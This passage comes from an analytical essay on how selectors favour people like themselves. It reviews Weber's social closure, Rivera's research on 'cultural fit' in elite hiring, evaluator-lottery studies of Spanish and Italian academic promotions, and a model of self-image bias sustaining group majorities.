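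Weber's original version of closure is narrower. He attributes the closure of families and love affairs to tradition and feeling, and reserves closure on grounds of expediency for cases such as economic monopolies, where members expect to gain by it. The expediency explanation can be proved wrong, because it requires an advantage that newcomers would reduce and predicts that members will relax the rules when newcomers would increase it. The prediction is useful only if a researcher works out the members' interests before looking at what they did, since otherwise self-interest can explain opening and closing equally well. Banton also complains that Weber gave many examples of closure but no comparable examples of closed groups opening up.

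Critics can also object that the theory infers motive from outcome. Weber recognised this danger, noting that sharp boundaries between ways of life may come from deliberate monopoly or simply from migration, when peoples who developed separately become neighbours. Cardona Jaramillo's own data include a small modern example. Among 125 children in two German kindergartens, those who spoke German at home had larger friendship networks but were indifferent to language when choosing friends. The children with weaker German preferred friends who spoke it well.

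One reply is to leave motive out of the definition of closure. Cardona Jaramillo, drawing on Parkin, Murphy and Tilly among others, counts unintended exclusion as closure if it has a similar effect on who gets what. This makes sense for a study of inequality, but it doesn't help with the preference claim, because it groups trustees who want to keep outsiders out with trustees who don't know of any. The better reply is to look for evidence of motive other than the result. There are some grounds for suspicion when incumbents tighten the rules soon after competition increases, or when they exempt themselves from a new requirement. Established practitioners often exempt themselves when a state begins to license their trade, although long experience may be a decent substitute for an examination.

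The hardest objection is that some groups exclude people simply because they lack competence. A hospital that refuses to let unqualified people operate is protecting its patients. Weber would agree up to a point, since *Open and Closed Relationships* lists maintaining quality as the first motive for closure. But he adds that this motive often goes together with an interest in prestige and profit, and usually with the scarcity of whatever the group controls. His examples include monastic orders and craft guilds. A guild's test could exclude bad shoemakers while also keeping the price of shoes high, and the shoemakers who set it might sincerely have thought only about quality.

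The number of people a profession admits can sometimes show whether it is maintaining a standard or limiting competition. A profession that wants only to maintain a standard can fix the pass mark and admit everyone who reaches it, so it admits more people in years when candidates are strong. One that wants to limit competition has reason to fix the number it admits and raise the pass mark in those years. This test does not work for a board with six seats, which has to turn away good candidates whatever its motives.

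## Cultural fit: how elite firms choose recruits

Some people who choose recruits want colleagues whose company they will enjoy. This motive is more ordinary than the fear among Kanter's managers that an unfamiliar newcomer will misuse their trust, or the fear among members of a closed group that a newcomer will take a share of their income. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) found this wish for enjoyable company throughout elite American investment banks, law firms and management consultancies. Employees there said they looked for "cultural fit", by which they meant a candidate's perceived similarity to existing staff in leisure pursuits, background and self-presentation.

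A first job at one of these firms put a graduate into the top tenth of American household incomes. The firms filled most of these jobs through yearly recruitment at a short list of prestigious universities. Any student at those universities could apply, but students elsewhere had little chance. Firms first screened résumés, usually by a minimum grade and extracurricular activities. One or two employees then interviewed each remaining candidate for 20 to 45 minutes, and candidates who did well had three to six more interviews in a row. The interviewers were working bankers, lawyers and consultants who had minimal training in interviewing and might later work closely with the people they approved. Recruiting committees usually gave the interviews more weight than the résumés.

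Elite firms recruit from so few universities that the narrow pool alone could make new hires resemble existing staff. A list of new hires therefore could not show whether evaluators prefer people like themselves. Rivera instead studied how evaluators chose among the candidates who had made it into the pool.

Between 2006 and 2008 Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring, 40 from each industry. She asked what they looked for and how they had judged recent candidates, and she had those who screened résumés talk through a set of invented ones. The invented candidates had all attended selective universities and met the firms' minimum grades, but they differed in sex, ethnicity, university prestige, grades, previous employer and pastimes. Rivera used the résumés to get evaluators to reason aloud. The résumés could not isolate the effect of any one trait, because several varied at once.

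She also spent nine months in 2006 and 2007 as an unpaid intern in the recruiting department of one firm, which she calls Holt Halliday. She could not sit in on its interviews, but she questioned interviewers afterwards and attended the meetings where they argued over candidates and decided whom to hire.

Rivera had planned to study gender and turned to cultural similarity only after noticing how often evaluators brought it up. She had no second set of interviews on which to test the pattern. Her interviews are better evidence of how evaluators justified their choices than of how much each consideration changed the outcome. Rivera says that her Ivy League education may also have led them to emphasise high-status pastimes. The meetings at Holt are a partial check because the people in them were making real decisions, but they come from a single firm.

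### Three ways that likeness helps a candidate

The firms required evaluators to assess fit, alongside technical and communication skills, when screening résumés and in both rounds of interviews. Of the 120 evaluators, 117 used similarity to judge fit when they discussed candidates, and 72 ranked fit as the most important criterion in interviews. One consultant thought fit should not count but assessed it anyway because firms wanted it. Such a requirement can make recruits resemble existing staff even when the evaluator has no personal preference for similar people.

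Evaluators reading résumés mostly compared the candidate with what they took to be the firm's personality. Blake, one of the invented candidates, rowed and played lacrosse and squash. The hiring manager of a law firm that saw itself as "scrappy" laughed at this list and turned him down, although his grades were good enough and he had relevant work experience, which is rare among law students. At an investment bank with an old-money image, the human resources manager picked him, along with a squash player called Sarah, because the two would get along on the trading floor. A lawyer at a third firm said he usually passed over anyone with many outside interests, since his colleagues had few. If evaluators had simply preferred upper-class candidates, Blake would have done well everywhere.

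In interviews, evaluators more often used themselves as the standard, assuming that someone who got on with them would get on with the rest of the firm. About four-fifths applied some version of what one banker called the "stranded in the airport test", in which the interviewer considers whether they would want to be stuck with the candidate in Minneapolis during a snowstorm. Many began by scanning the résumé for a shared experience to talk about.

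Evaluators gave two main reasons for caring so much about fit. They worked at least 65 hours a week and wanted friends around them at work. They also thought that people who fitted in would stay longer, which mattered to firms where most recruits left within four years. Neither reason has much to do with Kanter's. Evaluators told Rivera that the work was "not rocket science" and that the firm would train new people thoroughly, so recruits did not have the kind of discretion that makes trust essential. By Kanter's argument, the preference for likeness in such jobs should be weak, but Rivera found a strong one.

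She also describes two less official processes, each of which appeared in the answers of at least 94 evaluators. In one, similarity to a candidate changed how evaluators saw that candidate's merit, partly because it gave them better information. A banker who had been to Yale knew that its course in ethics, politics and economics was among the hardest there, while someone else might have thought it was easy and discounted the candidate's grades. Inside knowledge can also hurt a candidate if the interviewer knows that a course is easy.

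But evaluators also tended to define merit by their own histories. Those who had earned high grades thought grades were important, while those with lower grades thought they were overrated. One consultant, a former college athlete, ranked the two athletes first and second among the invented candidates. He declined to interview the others, who had higher grades from more prestigious universities and relevant experience. Rivera calls this "looking-glass merit". It is close to self-image bias, which researchers have studied more rigorously in settings where evaluators are randomly assigned.

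The other process is emotional. There were so many candidates to discuss that nobody got an offer without a champion, an evaluator who would fight for them in the final meeting. Shared experiences were among the things most likely to turn an evaluator into a champion. One banker said her best recent interviewee was a woman who, like her, had run the New York marathon. Another banker, who thought of himself as untypical of his firm, had fought for a candidate only once. That candidate, who got the job, was a shy man unlike the confident private-school types the banker's colleagues wanted.

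That last case suggests that the effect of such favouritism depends on who is already inside. Suppose that four interviewers, drawn at random from the staff, meet each candidate, and that a candidate gets an offer if at least one of them becomes a champion. Each interviewer has a 30% chance of championing someone from their own background and a 10% chance of championing anyone else. The staff come from two backgrounds, A and B:

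| Share of staff from background A | Chance of an offer for a candidate from A | Chance of an offer for a candidate from B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 59% |
| 80% | 70% | 45% |
| 100% | 76% | 34% |

Everyone in this firm favours their own background to the same degree, yet candidates from B do worse whenever B is the minority. This favouritism is too weak to preserve the firm's current mix. If equal numbers apply from each background, about 61% of the offers in the second row go to A, well short of A's current 80% share, so the firm will slowly come to resemble its applicants. To stay at 80%, it would need a much stronger preference or a lopsided candidate pool, which elite firms that recruit from a handful of universities already have.

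### Shared pastimes and shared values

Management researchers had used the word "fit" for years before Rivera's study, usually to mean a match between what a person values at work and what the organisation values. An auditor who goes cycling with the partners but finds their insistence on documentation tiresome has cultural fit in Rivera's sense but lacks fit in this earlier sense.

The best-known evidence that cultural fit benefits firms is about shared values. Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest American accounting firms. Those whose values matched the firm's when they arrived adjusted faster, were more satisfied and stayed longer. Auditors who went through the most intensive socialisation also came to match the firm's values more closely.

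Rivera's evaluators made a similar argument about retention, but Chatman's result gives it little support because they mostly selected people by how they spent their free time. Rivera had no data on whether recruits who shared the staff's pastimes stayed longer, or on how well anyone performed after being hired. She suspects that choosing people for intense devotion to leisure could even backfire in jobs that leave almost no time for it. Chatman's findings are also of little help in judging the harm claim, since a firm can keep a contented group of like-minded auditors for years without their catching more errors.

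*Two-Sided Cultural Fit* distinguishes shared values from shared perceptions of the organisation's culture. It links shared values to people's decisions about whether to stay, which they make when they step back from daily work. Someone might therefore understand a firm's unwritten rules perfectly but leave because they dislike them.

Cable and Judge (1997), in *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, found that recruiters could judge with some accuracy how well a student's values matched their organisation's. The study covered 38 recruiters at one American university and 93 of the students they interviewed. Each recruiter sorted 40 values into nine groups, from most to least characteristic of their organisation, which forced them to choose between values that everyone would like to claim, such as fairness and tolerance. The students reported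 their own values separately. Recruiters' overall sense of a student's fit had a large effect on whether they recommended hiring, and their recommendations affected who got offers.

A similar study by Adkins, Russell and Werbel three years earlier had found that a match in values had little effect on recruiters' sense of fit. Cable and Judge explain the difference by noting that the earlier researchers measured only the actual match, whereas recruiters can respond only to the match they perceive.

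Cable and Judge's recruiters seem to have judged something more relevant to the job than Rivera's did, but part of this difference comes from the studies' methods. Cable and Judge defined fit as a match of values and gave recruiters a list of values to sort. Rivera let evaluators explain fit in their own words, and they talked about squash and snowstorms. Recruiters could easily judge fit in both ways, and an interviewer who enjoys a conversation about sailing may sincerely believe that the candidate shares the firm's values. In a later talk reported by Kellogg Insight, Rivera said that hiring for fit can improve retention and productivity when fit means shared values, but that most organisations end up with "a copy of your existing employees".

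### Whether structure reduces the weight of fit

The three industries in Rivera's study interviewed candidates differently, which allows a rough test of whether better evidence about ability makes evaluators care less about how similar candidates are to them. The industries also differed in how much new recruits worked with clients and in teams. If evaluators wanted fit because of this work, consultancies should have cared about it most.

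| Industry | Content of the interview | Teamwork and client contact for new recruits | Evaluators who ranked fit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Informal conversation | Least | 30 of 40 |
| Investment banks | Conversation and basic questions about finance | In between | 26 of 40 |
| Consultancies | Short conversation, then a business problem lasting 20 to 30 minutes | Most | 16 of 40 |

Consultants cared about fit least, so the social demands of the job do not explain the ranking. The content of the interview might explain it, because a business problem gives the interviewer something other than charm to judge. In the earlier calculation about uncertain jobs, this makes the record less noisy. But most of the evidence comes from comparing law firms with consultancies. That gap, of fourteen people, is too large to put down to chance, though the gap of four between law firms and banks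 could easily be chance. Consultancies may also differ from law firms in other ways, such as attracting evaluators who already care more about analysis.

Even in consultancies, fit often decided the outcome once a candidate had shown basic competence. One consultant said that anyone who did very badly on the business problem would be rejected, however well they fitted. Another advanced a candidate despite his unimpressive answer, because he would soon be "everyone's best friend". At Holt, a manager agreed that a candidate had spoken well and handled the problem well, but argued that he was too intellectual, citing his interest in eighteenth-century literature and avant-garde film, and the firm did not invite him back.

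Interviewers' preference for people like themselves can also affect how they test ability. A consulting director told Rivera that interviewers who were quick at arithmetic wanted candidates who were too, while intuitive interviewers like herself preferred intuitive candidates. A test of ability also cannot restrain favouritism if the interviewer can decide who has to take it. One banker skipped the number questions when he was getting on well with a candidate, so that the candidate would not struggle.

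Properly structured interviews remove that choice, and McCarthy and colleagues found no sign of favouritism by sex or race in the ones they studied at a large organisation. Such interviews also predict performance fairly well. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (2026) reports that psychologists have substantially revised the older estimates of how well hiring methods work, because earlier researchers had over-corrected for employers seeing the later performance only of people they hired. Structured interviews still rank high. A small board could easily follow the advice the paper cites from Highhouse and Brooks, which is to split the judgement into parts, agree on standards beforehand, and have people score candidates independently before combining the scores.

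Unstructured interviews do much worse. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) cites a 2013 study by Dana, Dawes and Peterson in which some interviewees gave random answers. The interviewers formed their impressions just as confidently as when the answers were real, and interviewing made their predictions worse. The paper also quotes an estimate that judgements from such interviews could never explain more than 10% of the differences in job performance (a correlation of about 0.32), because interviewers disagree so much about the same person. If impressions and performance both follow a bell curve, an interviewer at that limit would pick the better of two random candidates about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

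These findings bear only indirectly on the harm claim. They suggest that evaluators who trust a feeling of chemistry judge candidates less accurately than they could. They do not establish that the people hired this way are worse at the job than a firm can tolerate, especially when every candidate has already passed a demanding screen. Evaluators also seldom find out how accurate their judgements were. In a 2020 survey that *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* also quotes, almost half of venture capitalists, who stake large sums on their judgement of people, admitted that they often invested on gut feeling. Only one in ten had ever checked their own record quantitatively.

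Another weakness of structure is that people can build their own likeness into the scoring. In *Physical Fit*, Rivera and Sølvberg (2025) studied hiring at selective employers in Norway, a more equal country than the United States. According to Kellogg Insight's *Does an Athletic Past Give Job Applicants a Lift?* (2025), Sølvberg interviewed 50 people involved in hiring and sat in on 61 job interviews and about 200 evaluations of candidates at nine organisations. These observations partly fill the gap in Rivera's earlier study, in which she had to rely on what interviewers said afterwards.

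Some of the Norwegian firms awarded extra points for a background in sport. Two lawyers reading one résumé were delighted to find a national champion. In finance, accounting, law and medicine, sport came up in more than 80% of the interactions with candidates, while in publishing and the arts it rarely did. Evaluators said athletes had determination and managed their time well, but they gave no such credit to candidates who had raised children or held a job while studying. Many of the evaluators were athletes themselves. Even if a firm applies the same scoring to every candidate, awarding points for sport favors athletes.

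Some employers preferred athletes for reasons other than similarity to themselves. Evaluators in health care thought athletes were less likely to use Norway's generous sick leave, and some law and finance firms wanted to win the national sporting events they competed in. Such employers may prefer athletes partly out of self-interest, including an interest in avoiding people with disabilities or poor health.

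### Varied in sex and race, alike in manner

The elite American firms spent heavily on attracting a wider mix of applicants by sex and race, and their human resources managers described this as a priority, but the firms also wanted everyone to be the same sort of person. One law firm's hiring manager proudly repeated what a summer recruit had told her after a weekend away, that the recruits were all different but the firm had obviously chosen them because they had the same personality.

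The firms could pursue both aims because applicants' pastimes were not closely tied to their sex or race in this candidate pool. Among Holt's applicants from the professional school Rivera observed, women were more likely than men to be competitive athletes or former investment bankers, and ethnic minorities were more likely than white applicants to have been Ivy League undergraduates. Holt hired women and minorities at higher rates than men and white applicants, even though most of its interviewers were white or male. Cultural fit was therefore not simply a cover for excluding women or minorities, at least at Holt.

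Rivera thinks, however, that hiring for fit excludes people by social class, whatever evaluators intend. Weber had long ago described shared lifestyle as a way for status groups to keep others out. The pastimes evaluators valued most were ones that candidates had pursued intensively for years, usually at their parents' expense. Rivera adds that poorer students are more likely to believe that classroom achievement will matter most, and so to spend their time studying.

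Class affects who gets an interview. Rivera and Tilcsik (2016), in *Class Advantage, Commitment Penalty*, sent applications from invented law students to 316 offices of leading American law firms. The students had identical academic and work records but differed in sex and in a few signs of class, such as sailing and classical music for higher-class students and pick-up soccer and country music for lower-class ones. Firms invited about 16% of the higher-class men to interview, compared with 6% of the lower-class women, 4% of the higher-class women and 1% of the lower-class men.

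About 80 offices received each version, so these rates represent roughly 13, 5, 3 and 1 invitations. The higher-class man's advantage is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two women could easily be chance. Rivera and Tilcsik also ran a survey experiment and interviewed lawyers to find out why class helped only men. Lawyers saw higher-class candidates of both sexes as better suited to the firms' culture and clients, but suspected that higher-class women were less committed to a demanding career.

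Because the résumés were otherwise the same, a pool effect cannot explain these results. Someone at the firms preferred signs of a privileged background, at least in men. It is unknown whether that person was also privileged, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a preference for a certain class than for people like oneself. The lawyers' references to clients also recall Beckman and Phillips's finding that clients influence whom law firms promote.

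The pattern differs elsewhere in the job market. The USC Schaeffer Center describes an experiment in which a researcher answered 1,048 job advertisements with two résumés each, sent a day apart. One résumé mentioned a tennis league and a classical music club, the other a bowling league and a country music club. The higher-class version drew significantly more responses for women applying to jobs dealing with customers. Employers filling these jobs might well be thinking more about their customers' tastes than their staff's.

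### Choosing juniors and choosing equals

Rivera's evaluators were hiring people for posts below their own, and they did not choose whom they interviewed. She says that similarity might matter either more or less when people fill positions of equal or higher status. A dull junior banker will probably be gone in a few years and has no vote, whereas a trustee may stay for a decade and help to choose the next one. Incumbents therefore have more to lose from choosing a bad trustee, which could make them look harder at competence or hold out for someone who agrees with them.

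They will also spend far less time together. If people prefer likeness mainly because they want pleasant company during long hours, the preference should be strong among judges who share a building all year and weak among trustees who meet for four afternoons a year. Kanter's argument does not predict that difference, since a trustee who attends so few meetings can still do a great deal of damage. Comparing boards whose members have similar powers but see each other more or less often would help separate the two motives.

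## Self-image bias: evidence from evaluation committees

Self-image bias, which the psychologist Pawel Lewicki described in 1983, is the tendency to judge others mainly on the qualities in which one is strong oneself. An economist who built a career on mathematical theory, for example, may sincerely believe that mathematical skill makes a good economist, and so rate a mathematical newcomer above an equally able one who is better with data. An evaluator can have this bias without distrusting outsiders, wanting to keep an advantage from them or caring whether they are good company. Rivera's recruiters seemed to have it when they defined merit by their own histories, but her evidence was mostly what they told her.

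Success may strengthen the bias. Siniscalchi and Veronesi (2026), in *Self-image Bias and Lost Talent*, cite a 1998 experiment by Amber Story and David Dunning, who told some people that they had succeeded at a task and others that they had failed. Those told they had succeeded came to see a closer link between their own qualities and those the task required. The same may be true of members of an academy or a prestigious board, who have been told that they succeeded for most of their careers.

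Ordinary appointments are poor evidence of whether likeness causes selection, because applicants and selectors are usually not matched at random. Inside Higher Ed notes that university departments with more women on their search panels may attract female applicants for other reasons, and the same may be true of the law firms Gorman studied. A clean test needs randomly assigned evaluators. Spain and Italy have chosen academic evaluators by lot, and economists have used the results to study how candidates fare when they happen to face someone familiar.

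### Evaluators drawn by lot

Before 2002, Spanish universities had wide freedom to choose their own professors. *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (Zinovyeva and Bagues, 2012) cites an estimate that 93% of tenured posts in the 1990s went to internal candidates, about 70% of whom had earned their doctorates at the same university. The government responded with national examinations, held from 2002 to 2006, in which passing was in practice equivalent to promotion. After candidates had applied, ministry officials drew seven evaluators for each examination by lot from all eligible professors in the discipline.

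Suppose that seven committee members are drawn at random from 70 eligible professors, and that two candidates each have their old thesis adviser among the 70. Each adviser has a one in ten chance of being drawn. If only the first candidate's adviser is drawn, that is due to luck alone. Over thousands of such cases, the candidates who meet their advisers should be as good on average as those who do not, even in ways that researchers can't measure, so a gap in their success must come from the adviser's presence. Candidates who know more of the eligible professors are more likely to meet one they know, but a researcher can calculate each candidate's odds and compare candidates whose odds were the same.

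The test also depended on evaluators staying on when they knew a candidate. Under the rules, they had to withdraw if they had a very close personal connection, but of 832 professors who drew their own former doctoral students, only 22 withdrew.

Zinovyeva and Bagues collected 967 examinations with nearly 32,000 applications. There were about ten candidates for each position, so a typical candidate had roughly a 10% chance. The last column below applies their estimates to that figure:

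| Who happened to be on the committee | Increase in the candidate's chance | Chance, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Thesis adviser or co-author | 78% | about 18% |
| Colleague from the same university | 35% | about 14% |
| Weaker tie, such as someone met at a thesis defence | 19% | about 12% |

Having an adviser or co-author on the committee helped a candidate about as much as a research record one standard deviation stronger, which is roughly the gap between an average candidate and one whose record is better than five-sixths of the field's.

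This is strong evidence that earlier ties cause selection, but ties involve more than similarity. A co-author shares the candidate's subject and methods, but also knows the candidate personally, may owe them a favour, and benefits slightly if a joint paper helps the candidate win a professorship. The lottery cannot separate these influences, but it does rule out the explanation that connected candidates succeed only because they are better.

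### Favouritism or better information

Evaluators may favour candidates they know because they have better information about them. An adviser has watched the candidate work for years, while the other six evaluators have a résumé and a presentation. But evaluators may also be lowering the bar for people they know. If they are using better information, the candidates they know who pass should turn out at least as good as the others who passed, whereas if they are lowering the bar, those candidates should turn out worse.

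Zinovyeva and Bagues followed candidates' research for five years after the examination. Candidates who passed with a weak tie on the committee were later more productive than other successful candidates, which suggests that the acquaintance had useful information about them. Those who passed with an adviser, co-author or colleague on the committee had weaker research records before and after the examination. In the journal version, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2015) also conclude that bias outweighs any gain in information when the evaluator is an adviser, colleague or co-author.

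Advisers may know about virtues that a publication list doesn't show, such as a willingness to help colleagues. Zinovyeva and Bagues accept that this may explain part of the premium but doubt that it explains all of it, because in a survey of 1,294 eligible evaluators, publications in recognised journals came out as the most important factor in promotion. Evaluators may not describe their own priorities accurately. But an adviser's private knowledge would have to be very valuable to make up for a visibly weaker record, and I would expect some of that value to appear in five years of research.

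For a board, this suggests that a trustee's recommendation of an acquaintance may be more useful than one of a close friend. The comparison is imperfect, because the Spanish evaluators usually did not have to work with the people they promoted. Trustees do, so they have reason to favor friends but also to avoid incompetent ones.

An evaluator can favour similar candidates without knowing them and without any bias. Bagues and Pérez Villadóniga (2008), in *Why do I like people like me?*, start from the observation that people judge a skill more accurately when they have it themselves. In their example, an economist reads a job candidate's paper, whose value depends partly on its mathematics and partly on the novelty of its economic idea. If the economist is good at mathematics but does not know the earlier literature, they can assess the mathematics but can only guess at the novelty, so it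 is sensible for them to rely mostly on the mathematics.

The formula used earlier for uncertain jobs shows the size of the effect. Suppose the reader puts a weight of 0.9 on what she sees of the mathematics and 0.2 on what she sees of the idea, with the remaining weight in each case on the average. One paper is 10 points above average in its mathematics and average in its idea, and the other is the reverse. The papers are equally good, but she scores the first 9 points above average and the second only 2. A reader who knew the literature but struggled with the mathematics would rank them the other way round.

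Bagues and Pérez Villadóniga tested this on the Spanish version of the television quiz *The Weakest Link*, in which contestants answer questions from labelled fields and then vote to remove the worst player. Contestants gave higher ratings to players who were strong in the same fields as themselves. The paper also cites research on Spanish public examinations, in which candidates did better when they were randomly assigned a committee that specialised in the fields where they excelled. The examinations come closer to isolating the effect of similar skills than the study of advisers does, because the evaluators did not have to know the candidates.

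Neither result shows whether the evaluators could not judge the other skills or thought them unimportant. The difference matters to a board that wants to correct the problem. A trustee who cannot judge a candidate's knowledge of computer security can ask an expert for a report, but a trustee who thinks security is unimportant will ignore the report.

### Shared sex and shared subject matter

The lotteries also let researchers test whether women do better when other women evaluate them. Bagues, Sylos-Labini and Zinovyeva (2017), in *Does the Gender Composition of Scientific Committees Matter?*, studied about 100,000 applications for professorships in Spain and Italy. Having more women on a committee did not increase the number or the quality of the women who qualified. Female evaluators were not significantly more favourable to female candidates than male evaluators were, and men became less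 favourable to women once a woman had joined the committee.

Gorman, by contrast, found that law firms hired more women when a woman was in charge of hiring. The hiring partners were not chosen at random, and the settings also differ. A professor's publications give the committee a good deal of evidence about ability, while law firms hiring new graduates have much less. By Kanter's argument, committee members therefore have less need to rely on social likeness.

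Similarity in research seems to matter more. In *Research Similarity and Women in Academia*, Bello, Casarico and Nozza (2025) studied 237 competitions for tenure-track posts in economics at Italian universities between 2014 and 2021, with 2,365 candidacies and three evaluators for each post. They collected 42,506 publications by candidates, evaluators and members of the hiring departments. A language model turned each abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that abstracts with similar meanings had similar lists. They used these lists to measure how close each candidate's work was to each evaluator's, in far more detail than a label such as "public economics" allows.

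Bello and colleagues found that candidates whose research was closer to the committee's were more likely to win the post. The association held when they compared candidates for the same post and when they compared the same candidate's results before different committees. Men and women were equally similar to their committees on average, but men were more likely to be very similar to one particular evaluator. That difference disappeared when the researchers counted only female evaluators.

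Average similarity across evaluators can hide a close match with one of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, a candidate whose similarity to the three evaluators is 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 has the same average as one who scores 0.5 with all three. Only the first candidate has an evaluator who works on nearly the same problems and might argue for the candidate, like the champions in the hiring meetings Rivera studied.

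This study is weaker evidence of cause than the Spanish one because it does not rely on a random draw. The hiring department appoints one evaluator from its own staff and names the pool that the two outsiders come from. Italian law also requires departments to advertise jobs by broad field, so a department that needs a pensions specialist might put its own pensions expert on the committee. A pensions researcher would then win because the department wanted one. Comparing the same candidate across competitions does not solve this, since departments' needs differ.

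The results on sex and subject are also somewhat hard to reconcile. If women's research is closer to that of female evaluators, adding women to a committee should help female candidates a little, even if evaluators ignore candidates' sex. The 2017 study found no such benefit. Perhaps the men's less favourable votes cancelled it out, or perhaps the effect is specific to economics, which is only a small part of the 2017 data. On present evidence, personal ties clearly affect who is chosen, shared subject matter probably does, and shared sex has little effect of its own in these committees.

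### What better-published evaluators reward

Since 2012, anyone who wants to become an associate or full professor at an Italian public university has first needed a qualification from a national committee. A computer draws the committee's five members from professors who volunteer and meet minimum publication standards. In *Top Researchers on Scientific Committees*, Makany and Zinovyeva (2026) used this draw to study the effect of having stronger researchers on a committee. Their data include about 60,000 applications from the first round and roughly 300,000 reports by individual evaluators.

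Replacing an average evaluator with one whose publication record was a standard deviation stronger lowered a candidate's chance of qualifying by 1.5 percentage points, from a base of 37%. It also led the committee to give more weight to the impact of a candidate's publications and less to their number. Self-image bias would produce this pattern, since researchers with influential papers would favor candidates whose papers were also influential.

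But these committees also seem to have chosen well. The people they approved went on to publish about as many papers as those approved by other committees, but published more of them in top journals and received more citations. The new associate professors they approved were about one percentage point more likely to become full professors within ten years, compared with a base rate of 17%. Evaluators who reward their own strengths can therefore improve a selection if the job needs those strengths.

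This evidence is somewhat circular. Evaluators with highly cited work chose candidates who went on to be highly cited, which will not reassure a critic who thinks citations are a poor measure of science. Later promotion is a slightly more independent measure, although the committees that grant it may share the evaluators' tastes. Most boards can't check their choices against even these measures.

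Makany and Zinovyeva found that strong researchers also influenced the other evaluators, who wrote longer and more complex reports and moved towards judging candidates by impact. One member's idea of merit can thus spread through a committee even when the others began with different strengths. However, serving reduced an evaluator's own output by about a fifth of a normal year's publications. Stronger researchers were less likely to volunteer again, so over time the pool of evaluators lost some of the people who had improved committees' decisions.

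### How a first majority can persist

A candidate who meets an unsympathetic evaluator will have no better odds next time if the successful candidates become the next evaluators and share the strengths of the old ones. Siniscalchi and Veronesi modeled this process mathematically with two groups, M and F, which stand for men and women in economics but could be any two groups.

In the model, equal numbers of young researchers from two groups, M and F, arrive in each period. Some strengths are slightly more common in M, and others are more common in F by the same margin. Every strength adds equally to the chance of producing good work, so the groups are equally able. Each researcher who produces good work is then judged by a randomly chosen established researcher, who ignores group and accepts only people with exactly the same strengths as their own. Each person accepted replaces a random established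 researcher and goes on to judge others. If evaluators instead accepted all good work, the groups would end up equal in number, whatever their starting sizes.

A small example shows why they do not. Suppose that there are only two kinds of researcher, theorists and data analysts, who are equally likely to do good work. In M, 80% are theorists, and in F, 80% are data analysts. The established researchers all come from M at first, so 80% of them are theorists. Now let 100 young researchers from each group produce good work:

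| Group | Theorists accepted | Data analysts accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| F | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 32 |
| Both | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 |

A theorist has an 80% chance of being chosen and a data analyst a 20% chance, whichever group they come from. M still gets 68 of the 100 places. The newcomers are also 80% theorists, like the people who chose them, so the next candidates face the same odds. M's share settles at 68% and stays there long after the original members have all left.

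The F researchers who get in are unusual for their group, since four-fifths of F's candidates are data analysts but only half of those accepted are. The body has become more mixed by group, but its mix of strengths hasn't changed, and the theorists from F will turn away data analysts from F as readily as anyone else does.

Established researchers may also believe, sincerely but wrongly, that admitting more people from F would lower standards, because they approve of 68% of the good work from M and only 32% of the good work from F. Siniscalchi and Veronesi prove that this mistaken impression arises in the general model too.

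The 80% figure makes the groups far more different than men and women are in most measured traits. With 57% and 43% instead, M would take only about 51% of the places in the example. In the full model, small differences matter more because evaluators look for many strengths at once. Siniscalchi and Veronesi use ten. An M researcher has a 57% chance of having each of the first five and a 43% chance of having each of the other five, and these chances are reversed for an F researcher. Researchers with all five of M's typical strengths and none of F's are therefore about 20 times as common in M as in F. When the simulated profession starts at 10% F, that share rises, falls back and settles at around 20%. In the top 20 American economics departments, women's share of assistant professors stayed at around 24% from 1994, with a small rise to 28% in 2024.

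### How fragile the result is

The model does not always produce a lasting majority. If strengths matter enough to the quality of research, people who have all of them produce good work so often that they eventually take over, and since they are equally common in both groups, the groups become equal. The tipping point depends on how many times likelier the best researcher is than the worst to produce good work. The majority persists only if that ratio is below

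¼ × (*r*^(*N*/2) + *r*^(−*N*/2))²

where *N* is the number of strengths and *r* is the share of the favoured group with a given strength divided by the other group's share, here 0.574 ÷ 0.426, or about 1.35. For ten strengths the tipping point is about 5.5. Siniscalchi and Veronesi set the ratio at 5, which is only just below it. With eight strengths and the same ratio, the groups end up equal. Nobody knows how many separate qualities a referee really considers, so the model is better evidence that self-image bias *could* sustain a majority than that it does.

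The assumption that evaluators accept only exact matches is also extreme. In an online appendix, Siniscalchi and Veronesi let evaluators accept anyone who differed from them in at most one of the ten strengths, and the groups became equal. Evaluators admit some people slightly different from themselves, who then do the same, until every combination of strengths is represented among the evaluators. They could not find any parameter values for which this failed. The imbalance returned when they removed a fifth of the possible combinations at random, which broke some of these chains, or when they made applying costly.

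With eight strengths and exact matching, an application cost of just 0.4% of the value of a research career is enough to give M a large majority where the two groups would otherwise eventually become equal. People whose strengths are rare among the evaluators expect rejection and stop applying, until F supplies only about 8% of the applicants. Anyone who then compared the newcomers with the applicants would see a pool effect, even though the evaluators' earlier choices had caused it.

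In the example with theorists and data analysts, suppose that a committee of five evaluators drawn at random decides by majority vote. A data analyst then needs at least three data analysts on the committee to be accepted, and the chance of acceptance falls from 20% to about 6%. If one supporter were enough, the chance would rise to 67%. A board that fills seats by majority vote may therefore lose its minority views faster than the model predicts, while one that lets each member occasionally sponsor a candidate may keep them.

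The model does fit some facts that it was not specifically designed to explain. It predicts that accepted F researchers will be better on average than accepted M researchers, because weaker F candidates have less chance of a lucky match. Siniscalchi and Veronesi cite a 2020 study by Card and colleagues in which papers by women received more citations than papers by men with the same referees' recommendation. Ordinary discrimination against women would also produce this result. Bello and colleagues provide more specific support, finding that the gap between men's and women's chances of winning shrinks after allowing for similarity of research. However, the gap may not disappear entirely, and the study is not based on a lottery.

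### Mentoring, quotas and other remedies

Mentoring has mixed effects in the model. Each young researcher meets a randomly chosen established one and can make an effort to acquire the mentor's strengths. The more the two differ, the more effort this takes. In the small example, a data analyst who retrains as a theorist raises their chance of acceptance from 20% to 80%, so many will want to retrain. If retraining is easy, everybody does it and the groups become equal, but the profession has no data analysts left. If it is harder, M researchers retrain more often because they are already closer to the typical mentor. M then keeps its majority, and F's characteristic strengths still disappear.

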